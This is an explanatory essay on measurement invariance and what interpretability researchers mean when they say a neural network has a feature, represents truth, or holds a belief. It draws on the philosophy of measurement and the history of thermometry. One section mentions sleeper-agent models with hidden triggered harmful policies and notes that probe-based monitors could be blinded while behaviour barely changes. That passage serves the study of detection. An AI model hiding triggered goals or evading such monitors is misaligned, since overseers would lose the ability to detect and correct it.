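# Measurement invariance when features, representations and beliefs are attributed to neural networks

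## What is being attributed, and by which measurements

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets from data. Developers choose the procedure, but they have to find out afterwards what the network has learned. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to do this by examining the network's internal workings. Its findings are usually attributions, such as that the network has a feature for the colour red, represents whether a sentence is true, or believes that Paris is in France. Every such attribution relies on a method of measurement, and a different method applied to the same network can support a different attribution.

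Suppose two teams study the same language model. The first team gives it 5,000 short factual sentences, half of them false, and records its internal activations for each one. The team then trains a small classifier to separate true sentences from false ones using only those activations. The classifier is right on 960 of 1,000 further sentences, and the team concludes that the model represents whether a sentence is true. The second team asks the model itself to judge the same 1,000 sentences, then asks again while deleting the internal quantity that the classifier relies on. The model gives the same answer for 996 sentences, and the second team concludes that the model does not represent whether a sentence is true.

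The teams agree about every number. Anyone with the same model, sentences and code would get 960 and 996 again, and in that sense both are observations. "Represents" is a theoretical term, a word for something that researchers infer from observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) gives two accounts of what makes a term theoretical. The simpler one is that the term refers to something unobservable, such as an electron or a gene. The other is that a theory fixes what the term means, as Newton's laws fix the meaning of "force". Interpretability has no theory as well established as Newton's laws. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede that satisfying formal definitions are elusive even for "feature", the field's most basic word, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers.

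So each team needs an assumption to connect its measurement to the term "represents". The first team assumes that a state represents whatever a classifier can recover from it. The second assumes that a state represents a piece of information only if deleting that information changes the answers. The measurements don't establish either assumption, and both have defenders. *Readout Representation* (2025), for example, adopts a definition very close to the first.

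### The instruments and what each returns

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them, and revises the list in a fixed sequence of stages called layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the list rather than overwriting it. If h₅ is the list after the fifth layer, then h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + m₅, where a₅ comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m₅ comes from a block that transforms the information already in the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running total as a shared channel that all components read from and write to. Recording it yields one list of uninterpreted numbers per token per layer.

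A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the entries. Researchers measure how strongly an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, with two dimensions instead of thousands, the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Researchers turned to directions because single entries, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

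The first team's classifier is a probe. In its usual linear form, a probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and predicts "true" when the result is positive. Training picks the direction and the constant that best match the labels. A probe returns a score for every sentence, an accuracy over a test set, and the direction. High accuracy shows that the information is recoverable from the activations, but the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth in the chosen sentences. A probe also differs from a thermometer, as *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) explains for learned instruments in general. Temperature is defined independently of any particular thermometer, whereas a learned instrument gets its mapping from training, and several different mappings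 can be admissible.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network, trained without labels, that rewrites a list of activations as a weighted sum of entries from a large learned dictionary, with nearly all the weights at zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, so the SAE uses few entries at a time. For each token it returns a short list of active dictionary features and their strengths. People or another language model then name each entry by inspecting the texts that activate it most. The reconstruction can be quite poor. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test with a dictionary of 16 million entries in which GPT-4, running on the reconstructed activations, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

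An intervention changes an activation while the model is running, and the remaining layers then compute from the changed activation. The second team removed a direction. In the two-dimensional example, this means subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1). The result is (0.8, −0.6), for which the probe's sum is zero. Other interventions overwrite an activation with one from a different input (activation patching) or add a multiple of a direction (steering). Each intervention measures a difference in behaviour, such as the change in how strongly the model favours "True" over "False". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that patching results can vary with the replacement activation and the metric.

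The second team's denial is also premature. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged answers after a removal do not show that the model ignores the information, since it may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route. Sometimes the test can detect little. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, but steering along the same direction never produced a truthful answer in 1,000 episodes per setting. The model's rate of truthful answers was already zero without steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

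Researchers who attribute a circuit to a network claim that a particular part of it carries out some behaviour. To find that part, they draw the network as a graph of components and connections. One automatic procedure works backwards from the output, replaces the values passed along one connection at a time, and discards every connection whose replacement changes the result by less than a set threshold. It returns a diagram of the remaining connections, and researchers usually add a score for how much of the behaviour those connections preserve on their own. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences, so that given A B C A B it predicts C. One attention head records at each token which token preceded it, and a later head uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier B.

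These instruments can give different results within a single experiment. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the invented case. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, judge factual statements after instructing it to answer wrongly. They broke down the direction of an existing truth probe into dictionary features and ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

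Next they removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone changed 6% of answers, compared with 1% for an equal number of random features. Removing features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many they removed. The probe's own score changed far more when they removed the probe-only features. This is a preprint about one model and one task, and the probe's direction as a whole does influence the model's answers, so the result doesn't fully support either invented team. It suggests that the model may use some of what the probe reads but not the rest.

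### Three things called invariance

When researchers ask whether such a finding is robust, they may mean any of three properties, all of which are sometimes called "invariance."

Agreement across methods means that several instruments give the same result on one network. The two teams lack this agreement. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* follows an older tradition in measurement theory that treats systematic disagreement between admissible procedures as evidence that the measurement has failed, not as noise to average away. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found disagreement in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from activations for the parts of the image showing the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions although probes recovered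 little.

Measurement invariance, a concept from psychometrics (the study of psychological tests), is a property of one instrument used across several groups. A vocabulary test has it if people with equal vocabularies can expect equal scores whichever group they belong to. When the instrument is a probe, the groups may be topics, situations or models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a failure of invariance. A truth direction fitted only on episodes where the model faced an ally no longer worked as a readout at the same layer where a direction fitted on mixed episodes still did.

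Invariance of a representation is a property of the internal state. A state that tracks truth is invariant if it stays the same when the sentence gets longer, changes tone or switches language. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on neural codes, requires a representation both to keep the relevant information and to filter out nuisance variables of this sort.

The invented model shows how these can differ. Suppose the probe's scores average +2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones, and further training has produced a second version of the model. Each row below gives a different possible set of results.

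| Invented result | Methods agree | Score means the same in both versions | State ignores sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the direction changes no answers; scores match across versions and lengths | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing it changes many answers; every score in the second version is 1.5 lower | Yes | No | Yes |
| Removing it changes many answers; in both versions the state itself shifts with length, so long sentences score 2 lower than short ones | Yes | Yes | No |

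In the middle row, the second version has a true average of +0.5 and a false average of −3.5. A score of −1 is therefore nearer the false average in the first version and nearer the true average in the second, so it should be classified differently in each, even though the probe and the intervention support each other in both. In the last row, true sentences average +3 when short and +1 when long, and false sentences average −1 when short and −3 when long. A cut-off at zero still separates the true averages from the false ones, so accuracy alone might not reveal that length also affects the scores.

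The separation depends on which groups one compares. If the groups had been short and long sentences, the last row would have failed on measurement invariance too. We also could not tell from the scores alone whether the state had shifted with length or whether the probe had mixed a separate length signal into an unchanged truth signal.

### Feature, representation, belief

The attributions differ in how much they claim, and "feature" is the loosest. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that it sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the property it stands for the content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several kinds of internal item that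 are called features, including linear directions and nodes in a circuit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) offers a sensible minimum by tying a feature claim to which features are meant, where they are in the network, and which recovery or intervention test supports the claim.

In its weakest sense, "the model has a truth feature" means that some direction responds to true sentences. Saying that the model "represents" truth adds that the direction has the function of carrying information about truth and that the rest of the network uses it for that purpose. A state with this function can be wrong, because it can register "true" for a false sentence. Saying that the model "believes" a particular proposition adds that it treats the proposition as true in its reports and choices across many situations. An accuracy of 960 in 1,000 supports the weak feature claim, but it doesn't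 settle whether the model represents truth and is very little evidence of belief.

Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Showing causal relevance requires an intervention, so by their definition the first team has not yet established even a feature. Two papers that report "a truth feature" may therefore be making claims of quite different strength, and readers can tell only by checking the methods sections.

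### What hangs on this for honesty and goals

The difference matters most when someone acts on the claim. To say that a model is lying is to say, roughly, that it believes a statement is false and asserts it anyway to mislead. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether today's models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

Some safety work can use a direction in a model's activations without settling what it represents. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input and then follow a hidden harmful policy. The detector was built from little more than the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Its score ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than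 99% of the time. That is enough for an alarm, provided the score keeps its meaning on the inputs where the alarm will be used.

The same survey, however, lists evaluating a model's alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes. A developer who reports that a model has no deceptive goals because a probe detected none is assuming that the probe works in that model and would detect such goals if they existed. Tiwari and colleagues' probe-only features show one way this could go wrong. Removing them disrupted the probe's reading but left 94% of the answers unchanged, so a modification could similarly stop a monitor from detecting a problem while barely changing the model's behavior. Conversely, a regulator who read only the second team's announcement might give up on detecting false statements from inside the model, even though the first team's probe classifies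 96% of sentences correctly.

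## Choosing between an operational definition and a theoretical role

The two invented teams contradict each other only if "represents" means the same thing in both announcements. If each team means only what its own test measures, both announcements are true. So anyone judging such a claim must first ask what fixes the meaning of its main term. It could be the measuring procedure, the term's role in a theory, or something in the network that the term names, whether or not anyone can measure it yet. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about these options for about a century, mostly with length, temperature and intelligence as examples.

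### One procedure, one concept

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it in the old way. He drew a similar lesson from Einstein's theory of relativity. Einstein had pointed out that "at the same time" has no definite meaning for two distant events unless someone specifies how to check, although physicists had assumed they knew what it meant. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that a concept is synonymous with the operations that measure it, a view called operationalism.

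Bridgman's main example was length, as Hasok Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman held that these are two concepts of length and, strictly, should have two names. He allowed scientists to keep one name if the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he regarded this as a practical convenience.

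Operationalism removes the dispute between the invented teams by treating probe-representation, which the model has, and deletion-representation, which it lacks, as separate concepts. But by the same reasoning, no two methods can ever disagree, because each measures its own concept, and no instrument can be wrong. Suppose the first team had accidentally swapped the labels on a third of its training sentences. We would want to say that the resulting probe is a poor measure of whether the model represents truth, but a strict operationalist can only say that it perfectly measures a different concept. Chang credits Donald Gillies with the general form of this objection, that if a method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it works.

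The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that concepts would multiply without end if each measuring procedure defined its own. For example, a probe that can read any of 40 layers, after training on any of 10 sets of sentences with any of 3 settings, would already give 40 × 10 × 3 = 1,200 concepts of representing truth. Hempel thought so many concepts would be unmanageable, but his main complaint was that multiplying them would defeat the purpose of having concepts. "Temperature" is useful because one quantity appears in the laws of melting, expansion and cooling. Scientists also revise their measuring procedures when they discover new laws, and they could not call this an improvement if the old procedure were the whole meaning of the term. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations, taken out of context, was going too far.

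### When a stipulated definition is harmless

Operationalism has a more modest version that survives these objections. Uljana Feest, whose work Chang discusses, argues that the psychologists who adopted operational definitions in the 1930s were mostly stating, provisionally, which observations they would count as signs of hunger or of a sensation, so that they could start experiments. In her view, they mostly did not intend these definitions as complete accounts of meaning. Researchers can also announce a definition, as Mussgnug notes in *AI Operationalism* that Pokhriyal and Jacques did in 2017 when they told readers that "poverty" would refer throughout their paper to one named index.

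Such a definition is harmless as long as the claim asserts no more than the definition does. One way to check is to replace the word with its definition and see which conclusions still follow. *Readout Representation* defines representation roughly as the first team does, which is legitimate. Under that definition, "the model represents truth" becomes "we can recover the truth label from these activations for 96% of test sentences". This implies that someone could build a classifier on those activations, but not that the model knows which of its own statements are false or that it would behave differently without the information. Because the claim is only about what can be recovered from the activations, the second team's experiment can't refute it. For the same reason, the claim can't support any conclusion about what the model does.

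Bridgman worried most about words that scientists carry, often without noticing, into situations where the original procedure no longer applies, and his caution is still valuable. A probe that separates true from false sentences about capital cities gives "represents truth" a clear meaning for such sentences. Someone who then says that the model represents the truth of its own plans has extended the term, and needs some reason to think it still refers to the same thing.

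### Meaning from a place in a theory

Rudolf Carnap wanted to tie theoretical terms to observation without requiring complete definitions. Words like "soluble" worried him. If "soluble" means "if someone puts it in water, it dissolves", then a match that burned up without ever touching water was soluble, because a conditional with a false first half is true in standard logic. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Carnap proposed a conditional rule instead: if someone puts the object in water, then it is soluble exactly when it dissolves. This rule leaves open whether the burned match was soluble. It gives the word part of its meaning, and other rules can add more. Philosophers came to call this general kind of link between theoretical terms and observations a correspondence rule.

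Two such rules for a state *s* inside a network might be:

- If someone trains a probe on *s*, then *s* represents truth exactly when the probe exceeds 90% accuracy.
- If someone deletes *s*, then *s* represents truth exactly when more than 5% of the answers change.

Together the rules imply that any state tested both ways will pass both tests or fail both. This is a factual claim and can be false, even though each rule looks like a harmless convention. It is false of the invented model, which had 96% accuracy but only 4 changed answers in 1,000. Hempel pointed out that once a term has two of Carnap's rules, forming the concept and proposing a theory are no longer separate activities. On this account, a disagreement between methods shows that researchers must drop or restrict at least one rule, but not which one.

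In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis explained how to define a new term using the theory that introduces it. You write down the theory, replace the term with a variable, and define the term as the name of whatever uniquely makes the resulting description true. Lewis compared this to a detective's account of what X, Y and Z each did in a murder, where we understand "X" from its role in the story before we know who X is.

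A very small theory of truth-representation might have two clauses:

T(*s*): reading a true sentence raises *s*, and raising *s* makes the model more likely to answer "True".

"The model's representation of truth" then names the one state *s* for which T(*s*) holds. The first team's direction satisfies the first clause but apparently not the second, so researchers would look for another state that satisfies both. If they find one, it is the representation, and the probe was detecting something that accompanies it. If nothing comes close to satisfying both, the term names nothing in this model. Lewis's definition also fails if two states fit equally well, which seems too strict because a network may store the same information twice. The definition is only as good as the theory it is built from. With only two clauses, many uninteresting states could qualify, including one that tracks how familiar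 a sentence is, if the true sentences in the test set happen to be the familiar ones.

In a related argument, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, 1955) holds that a psychological term such as "anxiety" gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations that link attributes to observations, attributes to each other, and observations to each other. Two very different tests measure the same attribute if the network links both to it. When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test doesn't measure the attribute, the network is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. The second team's result could therefore be evidence that the first team's probe doesn't measure representation, that represented information doesn't always affect answers, or that the deletion was a poor experiment.

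This is a realistic description of how researchers argue, but it leaves them a lot of freedom. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, complains that psychology has no well-specified networks of this kind. He calls what psychologists have instead "nomological sketchwork", which is loose enough to fit too many interpretations. Interpretability has a similar problem. If nobody has said beforehand how strongly a represented property should affect the output, almost any result will fit the network.

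### An attribute that causes the score

Borsboom's own answer is realist. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), he, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation isn't enough. A bathroom scale doesn't measure height, even though taller people tend to be heavier. Validity also doesn't depend on how much evidence anyone has collected. A thermometer can be valid before anyone has shown that it is, and a widely trusted test may measure nothing.

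When two methods disagree, a realist asks what caused each score. The attribute may exist but only one instrument responds to it, each instrument may respond to a different attribute, or there may be nothing to measure. Agreement is also less reassuring, because both instruments can be responding to the same irrelevant thing. In the invented case, the realist would accept the probe as a measure of truth-representation only if a truth-representing state exists and produces the high scores.

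Researchers who study networks can test the causal condition more directly than psychologists can, because they can change an internal state and rerun the model. Pushing an activation along the probe's own direction is not a useful test, because it raises the probe's score whatever that direction encodes. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), for example, adding one unit raises the probe's weighted sum by 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Researchers have to change the supposed attribute in some other way instead. They might give the model strong evidence that a sentence it had treated as false is true, then check whether the probe's score changes to match.

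The causal condition also isn't enough on its own. Before asking whether truth-representation causes the score, we have to say which state would count as truth-representation, and that requires something like Lewis's description of its role. So it seems best to use the theoretical role to specify what to look for and the causal condition to test whether an instrument responds to it.

### How thermometers came to measure temperature

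Temperature went through most of these stages. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) tells the history, and NYU's course notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of the original measurements.

A thermometer infers temperature from something visible, such as the height of a liquid. To know that the inference is right, you need to know how the liquid expands with temperature, and to find that out you need to know the temperature already. Thermometer makers marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, and divided the space between them evenly. When a mercury thermometer marked this way read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

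Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should produce a mixture halfway between the two. On the 80-degree scale he used, halfway is 40, and his mercury thermometer read 38.6, compared with 33.7 for alcohol and 19.2 for water. Mercury therefore appeared to be the most accurate. However, the calculation assumes that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton, whose theory of heat implied otherwise, rejected the result. Testing De Luc's assumption would have required a thermometer that was already trusted.

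In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. So he varied details that should not matter, such as the glass in mercury thermometers.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
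|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

At the highest temperature, two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault also put different amounts of air in two air thermometers, which measure the pressure of a fixed volume of air. One started at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury and the other at 583. In the hottest comparison they read 339.68 and 339.39 degrees, a difference of 0.29. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out, Regnault had shown that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals, but had not proved that it was correct.

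The table also shows that two methods can agree at one temperature and disagree at another. Mercury in ordinary glass matches the air thermometer to within 0.05 of a degree at 250 degrees, but differs from it by 4 degrees at 350. Someone who had checked only at 250 degrees might have concluded that the two instruments were interchangeable.

Regnault's test assumes that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. This assumption is enough to rule out some instruments, but not to identify a correct one. Broken thermometers that always read 20, for example, would agree perfectly with each other. The NYU notes raise the possibility that two types of thermometer could each pass the test and still disagree with each other. Regnault saw something like this on a small scale when a thermometer he had filled with a sulphurous gas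 read 317.73 degrees and the air thermometer read 320.68. Experimenters could also keep varying the details indefinitely, so at some point, as Mapping Ignorance observes, they had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

People also had ideas about temperature that did not depend on any thermometer. Kilns were far too hot for mercury thermometers, so in the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood built a scale based on how much small pieces of clay shrank when fired. He later converted his degrees to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, and calculated that each equaled 130°F, starting from 1,077°F at red heat. Silver melted at 28 on his scale, which converts to 28 × 130 + 1,077 = 4,717°F. The modern figure is about 1,763°F.

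The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell that Wedgwood's clay procedure was wrong without a better instrument. Chang quotes his reply that anyone who has worked with silver crucibles knows how soon silver melts after reaching a bright red heat. If the clay procedure had defined temperature in the kiln, Daniell would have been talking about something other than temperature. Everyone took him to be criticising the measurement, because they already accepted that a longer fire makes things hotter and that hot things cool when left alone. According to the data in the NYU notes, other methods put silver's melting point anywhere from 1,000°F to 2,233°F. These results did not agree closely, but they were much closer to each other than to Wedgwood's.

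The last step was to define temperature without mentioning any particular substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did this in 1854 by using an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat at one temperature, turns some of it into work, and gives out the rest at a lower temperature. He defined the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of the two quantities of heat:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If an ideal engine takes in 400 units of heat from a hotter source and gives out 300 to a colder one, the hotter source has 4/3 the temperature of the colder one. Defining temperature this way is close to what Lewis later recommended, which was to have a term name whatever quantity plays a certain role in a theory. But nobody can build an ideal engine, so the definition gave no way to measure a temperature.

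Thomson and James Joule connected the definition to real thermometers by measuring how far actual gases depart from an ideal gas, which would give the new temperature exactly. The NYU notes set out how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier used such measurements in 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure, T₀ is the temperature of melting ice, and φ is the departure from the ideal. This looks circular, because you need T to calculate φ and you need φ to calculate T. The solution is to begin with the uncorrected reading and improve it. Suppose that p is standard pressure, T₀ is 273, and the uncorrected reading, pv/R, is 546. Using 546 for T gives φ = 0.001173/8, or about 0.000147, and a corrected temperature of 546 / (1 − 0.000147) = 546.080. If you recalculate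 φ with 546.080, the answer changes by less than 0.0001 of a degree, so you can stop.

Shrinking corrections in one gas are not enough, since a calculation can settle on a wrong answer. Thermometers filled with different gases, each with its own correction, must also approach the same value. When they do, no single thermometer defines temperature any longer, and the air thermometer can itself be slightly wrong. Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration, in which you start from an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and then use what you have learned to correct the standard. He also suggests that the "real" values come into being only through successful measurement. A realist like Borsboom would presumably reply that ice melted at a definite temperature long before 1854. Either way, the history counts against strict operationalism. When mercury thermometers made of crystal and ordinary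 glass gave different readings at high temperatures, scientists concluded that mercury thermometers were not good enough in that range, rather than that the two types measured different quantities.

### Poverty as whatever the index measures

Mussgnug describes a part of machine learning where this kind of correction has mostly not begun. Governments and aid agencies want to know where poor people live, but household surveys are expensive and often years out of date. Researchers therefore train models to predict poverty from satellite images or phone records. *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) is a well-known example that used the call records of nearly all mobile phone subscribers in Rwanda.

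The model's target was several steps removed from poverty. An international household survey asks people what they own, and statisticians combine the answers into a wealth index. The researchers could not match the anonymous survey answers to phone records, so they telephoned about 900 subscribers, asked some of the same questions, and built an approximate version of the index. They trained the model to predict that approximation. Its predictions, averaged by district, had a correlation of 0.916 with the survey, which corresponds to about 84% of the variation between districts.

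That result is impressive, but it concerns only the last step and doesn't show whether the index is a good measure of poverty. Mussgnug argues that for the advertised purpose it often isn't. These models are attractive mainly because they can supply frequent updates between surveys, but the index counts possessions such as televisions and cars, which change slowly. A family that loses its income this month will probably still own its television, so a model could predict the index perfectly and fail to detect the loss of income.

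Other critics have blamed carelessness and suggested that machine learning researchers learn more about measurement. Mussgnug thinks this explanation is incomplete, because an author who knows nothing about the theory of poverty can still write "we predict the wealth index". Writing "we predict poverty" makes a convenient target sound relevant to policy. He finds the habit more often in papers that use the convenient index than in papers that predict measures designed for policy. He gives examples, not a count, and doesn't claim that anyone planned it, so the strategic explanation remains a plausible hypothesis. The effect on criticism is clearer, because if "poverty" just means the index, a critic who says that the index misses hunger is talking about something else. Mussgnug compares this to the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what the tests test.

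He leaves it open whether the same thing happens with features inside networks. It could happen if a group trains a sparse autoencoder, calls every dictionary entry a feature, and reports that the model has 16,000 features. By the substitution check, the report means only that the dictionary has 16,000 entries, a number the group chose before training. If the group then scores a second method by how many of these "features" it recovers, the first method has become the definition of success, and any difference between the two counts as an error in the second. The dictionary might be the better instrument, but the group would need evidence from outside the dictionary to show it.

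### Is "feature" at the stage of early thermometry?

The comparison with thermometry has some merit. Researchers have several instruments that partly agree, no independent access to what they want to measure, and no established theory for settling disagreements. On an optimistic reading, this is what the early stage of a successful science looks like, and having several competing definitions of "feature" is no more alarming than having several thermometers. Regnault's method also carries over. You can retrain a probe or a dictionary with changes that shouldn't matter, and if its results for the same activations then differ, you have found a problem without having to know the correct result.

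But the analogy has serious weaknesses. Temperature had an everyday meaning that people could use to reject an instrument's readings, as Daniell used his crucibles to reject those of Wedgwood's clay. "Feature" has hardly any use outside the methods that look for features, so researchers have much less to check a strange result against. Thermometer makers also had melting ice and boiling water, which anyone could reproduce well enough to mark a scale. Interpretability researchers can plant a known feature in a small artificial network, but a trained language model has no natural equivalent of these fixed points.

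The principle of single value may fail as well. A body in a steady state has one temperature, but a network's activations might have many equally good descriptions in terms of features, and then two instruments could give different results without either being wrong. Temperature is also a quantity, whereas features are supposed to be items that one can list and count. A better comparison might be the chemical element, which, as Chang mentions, Antoine Lavoisier defined as a substance that nobody had yet decomposed. That definition allows for revision, because chemists could remove a substance from the list of elements without changing what they meant by "element".

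Hindsight is perhaps the biggest problem with the analogy. We call those thermometers early because we know that thermometry later succeeded. In the same period, scientists who thought of heat as a fluid tried to calculate absolute zero, the point at which a body would contain no heat. William Irvine's method put it at −900°F. Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace obtained values from −600°C to −14,000°C, and Dalton's ranged from −4,000°F to −11,000°F, according to the NYU notes. These were also capable people working with imperfect instruments at the beginning of a science, but their results never converged because the theory behind the calculation was wrong. We can't tell from the present disagreements over features which of these two histories they resemble, so the analogy is a good reason to run Regnault's kind of test but not to expect a particular outcome.

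The choice between an operational definition and a theoretical role also need not be the same for every term. Stipulating that "feature" means a dictionary entry conflicts little with what readers already understood by the word. But "belief" has a long-established everyday meaning. Mussgnug quotes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's observation that beliefs and preferences have been part of common sense for millennia. Even if the methods section defines "believes" as a probe score above 0.9, a reader who learns that a model believes a bridge is safe will expect it to recommend the bridge, route traffic over it and be surprised if it collapses.

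## Stating what "represents" requires and testing each part

If "represents" gets its meaning from a role in a theory, someone has to describe that role in enough detail to test it experimentally. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and works out how to test each in a language model. A state represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to do its task, and the state can be wrong about the property.

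Harding imagines that BERT, an early Google language model, is judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. For this to explain the mistake, some state in the model must carry information about parts of speech, later layers must rely on that information, and on this occasion the state must have registered "verb" for a noun. A probe could show that the first condition holds, but not the other two. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks, not a strict definition, and makes them relative to a task, so a state might represent parts of speech when the model judges grammar but not when it does something else.

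### Information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If a variable x takes each value xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), its entropy is

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

If half the sentences in a test set are true, the truth of a sentence has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. If 90% are true, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "true" is usually right. Conditional entropy, H(s | r), is the average uncertainty about s that remains after you learn r. The mutual information between s and r is the amount by which learning r reduces the uncertainty:

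I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for real activations, because it depends on the probability of every possible list of several thousand numbers. But a probe gives a lower bound. Probes usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gives the correct label. On average this loss can't be smaller than H(s | r), so H(s) minus the loss can't be larger than the mutual information.

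Suppose that half of the first invented team's test sentences are true, and that its probe always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.96. The probe is right 96% of the time, so its loss is −0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04 = 0.24 bits, and the activations carry at least 0.76 bits about truth. An overconfident probe that made the same choices with a probability of 0.999 would have a loss of 0.40 bits, so it would guarantee only 0.60 bits. The activations are the same in both cases, so a poor probe score is weak evidence that information is missing.

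Harding says that a state carries information about a property if someone can find a probe whose loss on new examples is below some threshold. This condition is easy to meet. Each layer's activations are computed from the text, which can lose information about the text but can't add any. Any property that the text determines is therefore, in principle, at least as recoverable from the raw text as from any layer, and a powerful enough probe could compute the property itself. To study how later layers might read a state, Harding suggests counting only probes that could plausibly stand in for those layers, such as linear probes or the smallest probe that meets the threshold.

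### Three ratios and a causal condition

Information about truth is compatible with a state that also holds a great deal else. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate four things that researchers may show about a neural response r, a feature of interest s and other features n. They measure three of them as ratios:

- Sensitivity is I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes.
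- Specificity is I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the variation in r that carries information about s.
- Invariance to n is 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s). Among cases with the same s, it is the share of the variation in r that n does not explain.

The other dimension, functionality, means that later processing uses the information in r. It is a causal property, so it has no ratio. "Sensitivity" and "specificity" here also differ from the medical-test terms, which refer to rates of correct positive and negative results.

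A small example shows how the ratios differ. Let s indicate whether a sentence is true, let n indicate whether it contains "not", and let e be random noise. Treat them as independent fair coins, so each has 1 bit of entropy.

A state that holds the truth value s and the noise e has 2 bits of entropy. The state determines s, so their mutual information is 1 bit, sensitivity is 1/1 = 1 and specificity is 1/2. Among sentences with the same truth value, 1 bit of variation remains, all of it from noise, so invariance to negation is 1 − 0/1 = 1. If the state holds s and the negation variable n instead, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but negation explains all the remaining variation, so invariance is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

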